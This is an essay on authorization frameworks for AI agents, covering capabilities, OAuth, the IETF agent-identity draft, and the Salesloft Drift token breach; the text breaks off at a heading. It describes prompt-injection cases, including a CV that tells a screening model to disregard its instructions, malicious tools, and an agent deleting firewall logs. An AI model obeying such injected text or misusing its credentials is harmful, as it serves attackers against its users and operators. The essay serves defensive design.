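# Authorization frameworks for software agents in open, adversarial environments

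## What authorization is, and what enterprise systems assume about operators

Authorization is the part of computer security that decides what a program may do, to which resources, and on whose behalf. It depends on authentication, which establishes who or what is making a request, but the two are separate. A bank authenticates a customer by checking a password, and authorizes a transfer by checking that the customer may move money out of the account. An employee with a valid login may still not be allowed to open the payroll file.

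Companies built their authorization systems for software that known people write and run, and AI agents fit those systems badly. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as a function that sends an email or queries a database. Its operator is the person or organization that runs it and controls its code and credentials. Agents read web pages and messages from strangers, connect to services that their operators have never examined, and hand work to other agents. At every request, a service must decide whether this agent may perform this action, for this person, at this time, as South (2025) puts it in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for digital identity. Authentication has to identify both the agent and the person before the service can decide, but it doesn't determine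 whether the action is allowed.

### Lists, roles and capabilities

The most familiar way to record permissions is an access-control list, which states who may do what to each resource. A file's list might let Maria read and change the file but let the rest of her department only read it. With thousands of employees, such lists become unmanageable, so administrators group permissions into roles. Anyone with the role of accountant may open the ledger, and a new accountant gets all of the role's permissions on the first day. Lists and roles both start from identity, in that the system looks at who is asking and then looks up what that person or program may do.

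A capability is an unforgeable token that both names a resource and carries the right to use it. Unix file descriptors are close to capabilities. To read a file, a program first gives the operating system the file's name, which any program can do. If the system allows access, it returns a file descriptor, a number that points to an entry in a table the program cannot alter. The program then reads the file through the descriptor, and it can pass the descriptor to another program. In a system that uses only capabilities, a program cannot even refer to a file without a capability for it.

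Most everyday software relies on ambient authority instead. A program has ambient authority when it only has to name an object and an operation, and the system decides whether to allow the request based on the identity of the program or the user who started it. A word processor that Maria starts can open every file that Maria can open, including those unrelated to the letter she is writing. It has no way to specify which of its rights to use for which purpose.

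*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code, in a directory called SYSX. Users who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. To collect statistics on which language features people used, the engineers had the compiler write to a file called STAT, also in SYSX, and gave it permission to write to any file in that directory. The billing records were in the same directory, in a file called BILL. One user learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open BILL because the compiler had permission to write there, and the output overwrote the billing records.

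A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its own legitimate authority for another person's purpose. Hardy's account is still worth reading for his search for the bug. The compiler could not refuse to write outside the user's directory, because users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could not refuse names in SYSX, because some people had legitimate access to that directory, and the name did not yet exist when the programmers wrote the code. Refusing BILL would not have protected the other sensitive files, or those added later. The code was correct when written and became wrong later, when somebody else gave the compiler a new permission. Tymshare's rules for opening a file eventually needed fourteen logical operators, and each new clause either opened a hole in a program that had been secure or broke one that had worked.

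Hardy attributed the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, the user who ran it and its own permission over SYSX, and no way to keep them apart. Tymshare first added a system call that let a program choose which of the two it was using, but some applications needed more than two, and things other than files also needed protection. With capabilities, the compiler would hold one for the statistics file and receive another from the user for the debugging output. The user would have no capability for BILL and so could not pass one to the compiler. Hardy had a stake in this conclusion as senior architect at Key Logic, which made the capability-based operating system KeyKOS, but his diagnosis does not depend on that product.

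Capabilities solve the confused deputy problem only if the program reliably uses each one for its intended purpose, which an agent can't guarantee. The compiler's fixed code sends statistics to one file and debugging output to the other, and no user can make it swap them. In an agent, the language model decides which tool to call and with what arguments. An agent that holds capabilities for both files can still write to the wrong one if some text it has read leads the model to do so. Capabilities substantially limit the harm, because the agent can use only those it holds at that moment, but they don't prevent it from misusing them.

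### One OAuth grant, from login to refresh

OAuth 2.0 is the usual way for one web service to get limited access to a person's account on another. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes the practice that OAuth was meant to replace. A person who wanted a printing service to fetch her pictures from a photo site gave the service her password. The service had to store the password, could do anything on the site that she could, and kept that access until she changed the password, which also cut off every other service she had given it to.

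An OAuth transaction involves four parties. The resource owner is whoever has the right to decide who may use an account, file or service, here the person with the photos. The client is the program requesting access, here the printing service. The resource server is the photo site that stores the pictures. The authorization server checks access requests and issues tokens. The photo site may run its own authorization server or rely on someone else's.

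The printing service has already registered with the authorization server, giving a name and a web address for replies. When the owner requests prints, the service sends her browser to the authorization server with the service's identifier and the scope it requests. A scope is a label in a token that names the kinds of action the token permits. A photo site might define one scope for viewing pictures and another for deleting them. The owner logs in at the authorization server, so the printing service never sees her password, and a consent screen shows her the name of the service and the access it has requested. If she agrees, the authorization server sends her browser back to the printing service with a code. The service sends that code directly to the authorization server with its own credentials and receives an access token, a credential that a program presents to a service to show what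 the program may do. The printing service attaches the token to each request for a picture, and the photo site checks that the token is valid and covers the request.

The usual access token is a bearer token, which works for anyone who holds it, without proof that they possess a key. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) therefore requires that these tokens be protected in storage and in transit. A sender-constrained token works only with a secret key held by the program that received it, so a thief who copies only the token cannot use it. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley et al., 2025) recommends sender-constrained tokens and limiting each token to one resource server or a small set of them.

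Access tokens expire, so the authorization server may also issue a refresh token, which lets the client get a new access token without making the owner log in again. The client sends the refresh token only to the authorization server, and the new access token has the same scope or a narrower one. Because the owner doesn't need to be present, the client can keep its access long after the owner has forgotten approving it.

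OAuth removed the need for users to give clients their passwords, but it does not record what the access is for. A scope for viewing pictures covers the ten that the owner wants printed and the other nine thousand in her account. The token grants the right to view pictures, and the web address in each request specifies which one, so the client has ambient authority within its scope, much as the compiler had within SYSX.

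A service account belongs to a program, such as a nightly backup job, rather than to a person. Hardt provides a grant for this case in which the client presents only its own credentials, either to reach its own resources or under an arrangement made beforehand with the authorization server. No resource owner logs in or sees a consent screen, and the log records the program's name, which is accurate for a backup job. But when an agent serves two hundred employees through one account, the log does not show whose request led to which action, and the account needs enough permission for all of them. If the agent runs on an employee's own token instead, South points out that services often log its calls as if the employee had made them.

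According to industry figures collected in *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), only 21.9% of organizations treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are fixed passwords for programs. The rest lend them human credentials.

### What these models assume

Behind lists, roles, OAuth grants and service accounts stand seven assumptions. Inside a company each has a good reason behind it.

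1. Every client has registered, and someone has vetted it. Hardt has clients register before the protocol starts and leaves unregistered ones outside the specification. A company uses a limited number of applications, and somebody signed a contract or a change request for each.
2. The operator is honest and keeps secrets. Inside a company the operator is a colleague or a supplier, whom the company can dismiss or sue, and the credentials sit on servers that it controls.
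3. The code does what its reviewers approved. Programmers test conventional software before they release it, and it follows the same branches afterwards.
4. Input is data and not instruction. The name that a customer types into a form does not tell the billing program what to do next. Attackers have sometimes found ways to make it do so, but programmers know how to repair those.
5. A person consents at a known moment. An employee clicks a button for a task she is about to do, or an administrator approves an application once for everybody.
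6. Delegation has one step. The owner authorizes the printing service, and the printing service does the printing. Where one internal application calls another, the same company runs both and can read both logs.
7. One administrator can revoke access. A company is usually a single trust domain, the set of systems whose identities one authority vouches for. Disabling an account there shuts it out of every system that relies on that authority.

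OAuth's maintainers are aware of the problems with the first two assumptions. Lodderstedt and colleagues write that OAuth "initially assumed static relationships" among clients and servers, with the servers' addresses known in advance, and that this simple model stopped holding as OAuth came into wider use. Their list of attackers includes people who register malicious clients. Their recommendations protect a permission as it passes from the owner to the client and then to the resource server, but they cannot protect an owner from a client that abuses what she knowingly granted. For that, the system still relies on somebody having vetted the client.

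Agents put more strain on the assumption about reviewed code. An operator can give an agent a workload identity, a credential that proves which process is running, but Otsuka and colleagues note that it doesn't guarantee what that process will do next. The model plans as it runs, based on whatever it has just read, so it is hard to apply least privilege, the rule that a program should hold only the permissions its task requires. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asks the public how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, but offers no answer. In the meantime, the easy course is to grant too many permissions. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a guide that the Australian Signals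 Directorate wrote with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a calendar bot with access to everyone's meetings.

The assumption about input fails most completely. Prompt injection is text placed in an agent's input that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. An applicant hides a sentence in his CV telling the model to disregard its instructions and approve him for interview, and the model may do so.

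The problem resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent that completely by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it receives the operator's instructions and the applicant's CV as one sequence of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can train a model to prefer instructions from the operator, mark which passages are data, or scan for attacks. David C grants that some of these measures make attacks harder, but he doubts that any such measure will ever stop them altogether, and he describes the language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". That goes further than Hardy, whose compiler had a fault that a better operating system could remove. Even if David C is wrong about the far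 future, an operator deploying an agent now has to plan for some injections to succeed.

Consent becomes less meaningful as an agent takes more actions and runs for longer. South imagines a marketing analyst who tells an agent to shift an advertising budget toward whatever draws the most clicks. The agent may pause campaigns and move funds hundreds of times within seconds. If each change needs approval, the analyst will soon approve without reading. If one approval at the start covers them all, she has consented to actions she could not have listed. The agent may also still be working hours or days later, when the situation she had in mind has changed. Some systems check permissions only when the agent starts and then reuse the result. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that an attacker can exploit such an outdated approval.

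Delegation and revocation both fail when authority passes through several agents. Otsuka and colleagues judge that OAuth handles a single step of delegation well but has no adequate way to handle several. An agent that books a trip may pass the hotel search to a second agent, which calls a third. This sequence of grants, from a person to an agent and from that agent to others, is called a delegation chain. The hotel sees only the last agent. To know that the traveler approved the booking, it would have to verify every link, and each link would have to pass on less authority than it received, which is called attenuation. If the traveler changes her mind, she can revoke the first agent's access, but South finds no clear mechanism that carries the revocation down the chain at once when agents have passed on tokens without contacting the original issuer.

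### The open setting and its attackers

An open setting is one in which the parties have no prior relationship, share no administrator and may be hostile. South judges that existing OAuth works well for an agent that uses several tools inside one trust domain while its user waits, but may fall short once the agent crosses into another domain or works unattended. Official work has so far mostly addressed the safer cases. Booth and colleagues limit their project to enterprise uses, where companies can keep more control over agents and the systems they reach, and leave external agents from untrusted sources for possible later work. Their paper nonetheless drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, an Identiverse conference session on what NIST learned from them.

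Even an agent on a company's own servers, with a registered client and an honest operator, works in an open setting as soon as it reads email from outside. Most of the seven assumptions still hold, but the one about input does not. It therefore helps to ask which attacker is present and what that attacker starts with.

An attacker who writes hostile content has the least access. They hold no credentials, so they put the content in a web page, an email or a CV and wait for an agent to read it. A token thief does not need a model. The thief copies a token from a log, a badly protected server or a compromised supplier, presents it to the service, and receives whatever the rightful holder would have received. The Australian Signals Directorate adds that the thief bypasses any restraints the operator built into the agent's behavior, and that monitoring tuned to normal activity may not detect anything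 unusual.

Malicious clients and tools are participants that have been let into the system. A malicious client asks for consent under a plausible name and misuses the access it gets. A malicious tool can put instructions in its answers to the agent's requests. Its description can also mislead, since models tend to pick tools with persuasive descriptions. In one hypothetical scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and through it gains the power to alter contracts and approve payments, while the logs show a trusted agent at work.

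A compromised sub-agent exploits the trust that agents place in one another. It may have worked as intended until it read hostile content, or its operator may have lost control of it. Either way, the agent that delegated the task receives its output as a trusted collaborator's report, and an attacker can now use any authority the sub-agent was given.

The last attacker is an agent that no resource owner invited, though "attacker" is an odd word for it. A user tells an agent to shop on a website, and the agent clicks through the pages in a browser under the user's login. South observes that such agents bypass the controls that companies built for programs, because they look like the customer to the website. The customer has agreed to everything, but the company that runs the website has not. Which of them counts as the resource owner depends on whether the resource is the account or the site.

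### The test

Every case that follows is tested by asking which protections still hold if an attacker entirely controls the model's output. David C uses nearly the same standard when he equates the worst result of a prompt injection with giving the attacker direct access to the agent's tools. The test excludes the model's training, its instructions and any filter that relies on another model's judgment. That leaves the credentials the agent holds and the enforcement point, which is the component outside the model that allows or blocks each request.

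In another of the Australian Signals Directorate's invented scenarios, a company gives an agent the job of installing software patches and, to keep things simple, lets it write anywhere on its machines. An employee outside the IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs. Better training might have led the model to refuse, but that doesn't count under the test. If the operating system had let the agent write only to the folders where patches go, the agent could not have deleted the logs, whatever the model's output. The attacker could still have installed a harmful patch, unless a separate program checked the vendor's signature on each one. Besides passing or failing a design, the test therefore produces a list of what the attacker can still do, and the operator has to decide whether that list is tolerable.

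The standard is strict, and meeting it makes an assistant less useful. David C relays a rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of any party whose information it processes. An assistant that follows the rule can read a stranger's email, but can then do only what the stranger could have done, which rules out much of what people want from an assistant. Operators will often accept some risk instead. Training and filters, which don't count toward the standard, then matter because they determine how often an attack succeeds.

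A token thief doesn't have to go through a model, so the question becomes what someone could do with the token alone. The test helps least with the uninvited agent, because the model may be doing exactly what its user asked, and the dispute is over whether the user's permission was enough.

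## The standards approach: the IETF draft on agent identity

Standards written for other kinds of software already address several of the problems that agents cause. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo et al., 2026) combines those standards into one design. Its six authors work at Defakto Security, AWS, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI, and Okta. They published the proposal through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains OAuth and many other internet standards. They treat an agent as a workload, meaning a running program, such as a web server or a nightly backup job, that needs its own identity to deal with other programs.

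The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit and that expires after six months at most. Kasselman and colleagues presented it in June 2026 to the IETF's working group on Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE). The minutes, the IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026), record broad support for taking on the topic, though Yaron Sheffer, who was otherwise keen on the work, complained that the text felt like a "shopping list of standards". The last version under the original name appeared on July 6. By September 9 the group had adopted the proposal and replaced it with its own draft, draft-ietf-wimse-aims. Adoption commits the group to working on the text but doesn't commit it to any particular part.

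### An agent gets a name and a credential

Suppose Maria, a buyer at an office-furniture retailer, asks a purchasing agent to reorder forty desk lamps from a supplier. A service must know which agent is calling before it can decide what that agent may do. In the July version of the draft, every agent has exactly one WIMSE identifier, an address that names one workload within a trust domain. The most established kind comes from SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, which many companies already use for ordinary software. The retailer might name its agent `spiffe://retailer.example/agents/purchasing`, where `retailer.example` is the trust domain and the path after it names the agent within that domain.

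Any program can claim that address, so the agent also needs a credential to prove that the address is its own. The retailer's identity service signs a short document that links the address to a public key, and the agent keeps the matching private key. The agent can prove that it holds the private key when it opens an encrypted connection, or it can sign each request. If a proxy or load balancer ends that connection and opens a new one to the service behind it, the service can't identify the agent from the new connection, but it can still check the signature on each request.

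The identity service issues the credential only after checking the agent's runtime, a step that Kasselman and colleagues call posture assessment. The service might confirm that the process started from software that reviewers approved and runs on the intended machine with the intended configuration. Special hardware can supply stronger evidence. The draft prescribes no particular check. A single signal may be enough for a low-risk agent, while a riskier agent may need several.

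The credential expires soon, perhaps after an hour, and the service repeats the check before renewing it. A static API key, by contrast, works for anyone who copies it, often for years, and doesn't identify the program that uses it. Short lifetimes also let the retailer shut an agent out easily, by not renewing its credential. Sheffer asked for a proper procedure for retiring agents as well, because investigators may need to look up an identifier long after the agent has gone. He made the request in a review on the group's mailing list, which Bu (2026) quotes in full in *Re: Review of draft-klrc-aiagent-auth*. The July version of the draft still covers only issuing and renewing credentials.

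### One token with two names

The credential establishes which agent is calling but gives it no right to order anything. For that the retailer uses OAuth, much as the photo-printing service did. Maria logs in at the retailer's authorization server and approves the access, and the agent collects an access token. The main change is that the agent identifies itself to the server with its short-lived credential, where many clients would use a stored secret. The token might contain these fields:

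| Field | Example value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | the retailer's authorization server | who issued the token |
| `client_id` | `spiffe://retailer.example/agents/purchasing` | the agent making the request |
| `sub` | `maria` | the person for whom the agent acts |
| `aud` | the retailer's purchasing tool | the service that should accept the token |
| `scope` | `stock.read orders.create` | the kinds of action it permits |
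| `exp` | 10:15 today | when it stops working |

The purchasing tool has to check both the agent and the person, so the retailer can set rules for the pair. Maria might have a limit of $5,000 per order, and the agent a limit of $1,500 when it acts for her. The log then shows that the agent placed the order on Maria's behalf.

To fill the order, the purchasing tool has to check the warehouse database. Kasselman and colleagues tell developers to use token exchange for this step. The tool sends the agent's token to the authorization server and receives a different one, which is addressed to the warehouse database and permits only reading stock levels. If the tool forwarded the agent's token instead, anyone who controlled the database could send that token back to the purchasing tool and place orders in Maria's name.

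A transaction token is narrower still. The purchasing tool may consist of several programs that check the price, reserve the budget, and write the order. If they pass the access token among themselves, it can end up in a log or a crash report, where a thief could find it and use it to start a new order. The tool can therefore trade the access token for one tied to a single operation, with its own identifier and the details of the order, here forty lamps for $1,200. A thief can't raise the amount or use the token for a second order, and it soon expires. It doesn't protect Maria from earlier mistakes, though. If the model has already asked for four hundred lamps instead of forty, the transaction token will carry that order unchanged.

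A tool may also exchange a transaction token for a new access token when it needs to call another service. Sheffer objected that this is circular, since the transaction token came from an access token, and that nothing ensures the permissions stay the same or get narrower through these exchanges. The July version keeps the arrangement and does not address his objection.

### Crossing to another company

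The supplier's order system accepts tokens only from the supplier's authorization server, so the agent can't use the retailer's token there. The agent first asks the retailer's server to exchange that token for an authorization grant, a signed statement addressed to the supplier's server. The agent then presents the grant to the supplier's server, which checks the signature, applies its own rules, and issues a token for the order system. Each company makes its own authorization decision, and the supplier never receives a token that works on the retailer's systems.

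A variant suits a company that rents many online applications and has one login service for all of them. If the applications' authorization servers all trust that login service, its statement that Maria has logged in is enough to start the process, so she doesn't have to log in again for each application.

In either form, the supplier's server must already have a reason to trust the retailer's. The two companies have a prior relationship, so this is not yet an open setting, even though they don't share an administrator. A supplier that has never dealt with the retailer can verify the grant's signature if it can find the right key, but it has no basis for accepting what the grant contains.

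The supplier may not need to know who Maria is, either. Kasselman and colleagues require such exchanges to disclose only what the other company needs for its decision. This matters because, as Flanagan (2026) explains in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, an agent's requests can reveal what a person is trying to do and under what constraints. For example, a flight search could reveal that a traveler has a medical condition and is going to a job interview without her employer's knowledge. The stable identifiers that help an auditor follow a task from one service to the next could also help companies connect a person's activities across services.

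### Approval and revocation

Many agents pause before a risky step and show the user a confirmation button. Kasselman and colleagues do not count a click on that button as authorization. The confirmation has to result in a grant from the authorization server before the agent accesses a protected resource. The grant matters because the supplier's order system cannot detect a click in the retailer's software and would have only the agent's report that Maria clicked. A faulty or compromised agent could skip the confirmation, or it could show Maria an order for forty lamps and submit one for four hundred.

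The draft recommends a protocol called Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA). When a request needs Maria's approval, the agent asks the authorization server to contact her. The server sends a notification to an app on her phone, where she approves or refuses. Her answer goes to the server without passing through the agent. If she refuses, the server issues no token. An attacker who controls the model's output cannot fake her answer, as long as the service requires a token that the server issues only with her approval.

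CIBA was not designed for agents. The client has to start the process, which fits badly when a need for approval arises halfway through a task. The draft acknowledges this, and the IETF minutes record some debate over whether late approvals belong in the application instead. Sheffer added that CIBA assumes a separate device, while the agent may be running on the same phone that receives the notification. He also pointed out that login confirmations normally guard against an outside attacker, whereas here the danger is that the agent exceeds its permission. A notification that reads "Allow purchasing agent to create orders?" would not help Maria notice the extra 360 lamps, so she needs to see the order as the server received it.

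She also needs to read it. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, compares frequent approval requests to an attack in which attackers send a person login notifications until she taps "approve" to make the notifications stop. A user whose agent asks too often learns the same habit, even with no attacker involved.

Maria's permission may also have to end before the token expires, for example, if she leaves the company at noon. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework gives systems a common way to notify each other of such events. The retailer's identity service can report that her account no longer works, or that someone seems to be reusing a stolen token, and each service that receives the message is supposed to discard its stored tokens or recheck its rules. Kasselman and colleagues require recipients to act without undue delay but don't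 require services to subscribe. If the supplier hasn't subscribed, its own token keeps working until it expires, so that token's lifetime can matter more than the revocation system.

The IETF draft requires tamper-evident logs for reconstructing events afterwards. Each entry must include the agent, the person it acted for, the resource, the requested action, the decision, the time, and an identifier linking it to related entries. The retailer could then trace the lamp order from Maria's request to the supplier's server, provided the supplier shares its part of the record.

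### Keeping credentials away from the model

Kasselman and colleagues separate the language model from the program around it. The program sends the model the task and whatever it has read so far. The model chooses a tool, and the program makes the call and attaches the token. The program then sends the result back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the task is done. Because the model never needs a token for its part, Kasselman and colleagues forbid it access to any credential. If the token were in the model's input, an instruction hidden in a supplier's catalog could lead the model to copy it into an email, and the attacker could then use the token without the agent.

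Sheffer requested the rule in a review, arguing that the model is the part of an agent most exposed to prompt injection. Following it takes more than keeping tokens out of prompts. According to NIST, people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. If the purchasing agent can run commands on its machine, the model can issue a command to read such a file, and the program will return the contents. A tool can also request information from the user through the agent, and Fisher and Galluzzo warn that someone could use this to request a password. They recommend running local agents in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where a program can reach only a few files and services.

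Even if the rule holds, an attacker who controls everything the model produces can still use the token, though not take it. The surrounding program attaches the token to whichever call the model selects, so the attacker can order the wrong goods or send them to another address if the token's scope and the purchasing tool's own rules allow it. Hardy's compiler had the same problem, because it used its own authority on a file that someone else chose.

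In reply to Sheffer, Bu proposed a remedy in which a separate component would hold the keys and tokens, accept only narrowly defined requests from the model, and be able to refuse them. It might refuse any order above $1,500 or any delivery address outside the retailer's list, regardless of what the model had read. The component would be an enforcement point and would pass the test for every limit written into it. The July version bars the model from seeing credentials but doesn't require such a component.

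### From a sentence to a permission

Maria's request for forty desk lamps doesn't specify the permissions her agent needs, such as a token with the scope `orders.create`. Kasselman and colleagues call her request a mission and expect a planning step to turn it into a list of services and permissions before the agent asks for access. They don't cover how to do this. Even this small request leaves a lot open, including the maximum price and whether a similar lamp would do if hers is out of stock.

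The language model is the obvious candidate to write the request for permission because it can interpret the sentence, but an attacker who controls the model's output would then also control the request. The authorization server can still refuse the request if its policy provides grounds to. The IETF draft also leaves the content and format of that policy to each company, but recommends that it be versioned and open to review, and that all components apply it consistently.

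The draft stops there for a fair reason, since a hospital and a furniture retailer need different rules. Sheffer replied that different rules may still need a common language. If the retailer limits its agent to lamps under $40 and the supplier's server can't interpret that limit, the supplier can't enforce it. He asked that the draft either cover policies that cross company boundaries or explain why no standard is necessary. The July version offers roughly the justification he had found inadequate.

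NIST mentions Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that lets a client ask for a specific action in detail instead of a broad scope. Booth and colleagues are considering Next Generation Access Control, a standard for writing rules about users, objects, and their attributes that can change in response to events. With these, the retailer could write down "forty lamps, under $40 each, delivered to the main warehouse" and have a server enforce it, but somebody would still have to decide that this is what Maria meant. Fisher and Galluzzo describe one approach in which the user approves a "flight plan" of the agent's actions in advance, so a person would at least review the model's interpretation before the agent gets permission.

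### What a valid identity leaves open

Prompt injection doesn't change the program that the runtime checks examine. After the purchasing agent reads a catalog with hidden instructions, its code, machine, and configuration are the same as before, so the identity service will find nothing wrong and renew the credential. More frequent checks of the same kind wouldn't help.

The checks also don't show whether the operator is honest. The retailer's own identity service issues the retailer's identifiers, and Kasselman and colleagues allow it to rely on the operator's assertions, among other signals. This is sensible inside one company, because the company is protecting itself from mix-ups and intruders. For the supplier, though, it means that a dishonest company can give a malicious agent a valid identity.

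The supplier can still use the identity to bill, block, or sue the operator. How useful that is depends on what the operator stands to lose. An established retailer has assets and a reputation at stake, but someone with a newly registered domain can abandon it and come back under another name with equally valid credentials.

Sheffer thinks the workload model fits software that a company builds and runs itself, but fits much less well when the company buys agents from vendors and combines them. The retailer may be unable to inspect a rented agent's runtime or install its own credentials there. It then has to rely on the vendor's assurances, and the design doesn't record how far that trust extends.

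### Combine old standards or write new ones

At the June meeting, the authors argued that fear and uncertainty about AI had created an illusion that everything was new, which encouraged people to invent "AI" protocols. In their view AI is software, so it makes sense to identify the missing pieces and add only those. They warned that OAuth looks simple but has many security edge cases, which a new protocol would have to deal with again. Some of the design is already in use. The IETF minutes list pages from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Snowflake on workload identity federation, in which a program trades a credential from one system for access to another.

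NIST takes much the same position. In a post, Fisher and Galluzzo argue that agents mostly revive old failures, such as shared passwords and permanent keys, and that protocols for agents should build on today's identity standards. They are less confident about agents that customers bring. A company has little or no control over such an agent's identity, and if the customer has given it her password, the company may not be able to tell the agent from the customer. Some commenters on the post were unconvinced. One wrote that an agent can drift from what the person originally intended as it switches tools or finds another route to the goal, even when every identity is known and every authorization is valid.

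Some of the "existing standards" are also unfinished. In June 2026, the IETF's *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments* page still listed the specifications for the WIMSE identifier, its credentials, and its proof tokens as drafts. The agent identity draft doesn't specify when a company needs each layer. Sheffer suggested using WIMSE alone for calls inside one company where nobody has delegated anything, and adding OAuth only when the service needs to know on whose behalf the agent is acting. Without such a rule, two companies could both follow the draft and still have systems that don't work together.

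Dick Hardt, who edited the OAuth 2.0 framework in 2012, proposed a new protocol in March 2026. *AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) would have agents sign every request, which would do away with bearer tokens and shared secrets. The protocol carries the agent's identity alongside the user's and lets the agent check that the service it has reached is genuine. A server may reply that it has accepted a request and will finish it later. That would suit an approval that takes Maria twenty minutes, a case CIBA fits poorly.

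The design has changed quickly. In April Hardt described three types of token and a way for authorization servers in different domains to work together. His August version had four modes of access, from a service that only recognizes the agent's identity to an arrangement among four parties, and treated agent governance as a separate layer. By September 25 the draft had five modes. AAuth remains one person's draft, and no IETF group has adopted it.

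Other frameworks are competing with the IETF draft, which is the fragmentation that Kasselman and colleagues fear. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026) announced a new name, Know Your Agent Operating System, for a framework that the foundation hopes to extend across the protocols agents use.

The two sides differ less technically than their argument suggests. Kasselman and colleagues also let agents sign each request. *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that the IETF's OAuth group discussed tying OAuth tokens to signed requests in a similar way in September, though discussion there doesn't amount to acceptance. The relationship between the parties is a better basis for choosing between the two approaches. A company that runs its own agents and already has an OAuth server gains little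 from starting again. The case for something new is stronger when an agent contacts a service with which its operator has no arrangement, because the July draft offers the least in that situation. A signature doesn't help in either design once an attacker controls the model, since the surrounding program will sign any request the model produces.

### Trusting the platform's operator

One of the missing pieces has already led to a separate proposal. Companies increasingly run agents on someone else's platform, and one customer may have thousands of them, many short-lived, so an administrator can't register each one with every service it needs. In August 2026, Paul Carleton of Anthropic drafted a solution, *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), which he presented as a specific application of the framework by Kasselman and colleagues. By November 2 he had four co-authors, from OpenAI,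 Okta, Defakto Security, and Ping Identity, three of whom had worked on the broader draft.

 The revised version, by Carleton, Campbell and colleagues (2026), also titled *Workload Authorization Grant*, works as follows.

Suppose the retailer's agents run on such a platform and need access to the supplier's order system. The platform's identity provider gives each agent an identifier that is never reassigned, so a new agent can't inherit an old one's permissions. The supplier's administrator configures the authorization server once to trust that provider. When an agent needs access, the provider signs a grant naming the agent, and the agent exchanges the grant for an access token. The supplier's server applies its own policy to each agent, even one it has no record of, and that policy can take into account what the provider asserts about the agent. For example, the supplier might admit only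 agents that the provider describes as belonging to the retailer's purchasing department, and let them read prices.

Under this arrangement, the supplier decides to trust one named operator instead of assuming that somebody has vetted every client. The supplier relies on the platform to identify agents correctly, describe them truthfully, and protect its signing key. This requires considerable trust, but an administrator can see the decision, limit it through policy, and reverse it in one place. Under the July draft, nothing would have recorded the same trust if the agent was rented.

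The proposal covers only agents acting on their own behalf, so an order placed for Maria would need another mechanism to carry her permission. Carleton and colleagues describe their text as early and exploratory, and they leave open whether it should be a separate document. The design also concentrates risk in the platform's signing key. Someone who steals the key can invent agents that the supplier has never seen, and the server, by design, will not reject them for being new. What those agents can do depends on the supplier's policy.

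## Stolen tokens: the Salesloft Drift breach

When one operator holds tokens for hundreds of companies, a single break-in can expose them all. This happened in August 2025 to Salesloft, whose product Drift is an AI chat agent that talks to visitors on other companies' websites. Many of Drift's customers had connected it to Salesforce, a service where companies keep their sales contacts, deals, and support requests. Salesloft held the OAuth tokens for those connections, which let Drift access each customer's records without anyone logging in. A thief copied the tokens and used them to export the records.

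In *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Larsen, Lin and colleagues at Google (2025) date the exports from as early as August 8 until at least August 18. The thief counted the records in a customer's account, then copied them in bulk, including support requests. Larsen and colleagues think the thief mainly wanted credentials. People paste passwords and access keys into support requests, and the thief searched the exported data for anything that would give access to another system, such as keys to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The thief also deleted the export jobs to hide the theft, but the logs survived. On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens.

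It is unclear how many companies lost data. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations, while Salesforce referred to a "small number of customers". In November, Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) gave 700 as the number of actual victims.

### From source code to customer tokens

Salesloft hired Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, and posted Mandiant's findings in the Clari/Salesloft *Trust Center*. The intrusion began on March 22, more than four months before the first known export. Until June, the thief had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a site where companies store source code. They downloaded code, added a guest user, and used personal access tokens, which let a program act as a particular GitHub user, to look for more secrets. They then got into Drift's AWS environment and took the customers' OAuth tokens.

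In September 2025, the news site CyberScoop pointed out that Salesloft had not explained how the thief entered the GitHub account or why the tokens were in the cloud environment. Some server must be able to read the tokens, because Drift has to reach Salesforce whenever a visitor starts a chat, at any hour. It would be more useful to know how much control of the cloud environment the thief needed to read them. According to Mandiant's closing summary, the thief also took secrets from environment variables, the settings a program reads when it starts. Those secrets may have let the thief move from the code to the cloud, though Salesloft doesn't make that connection.

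### Why Salesforce let the thief in

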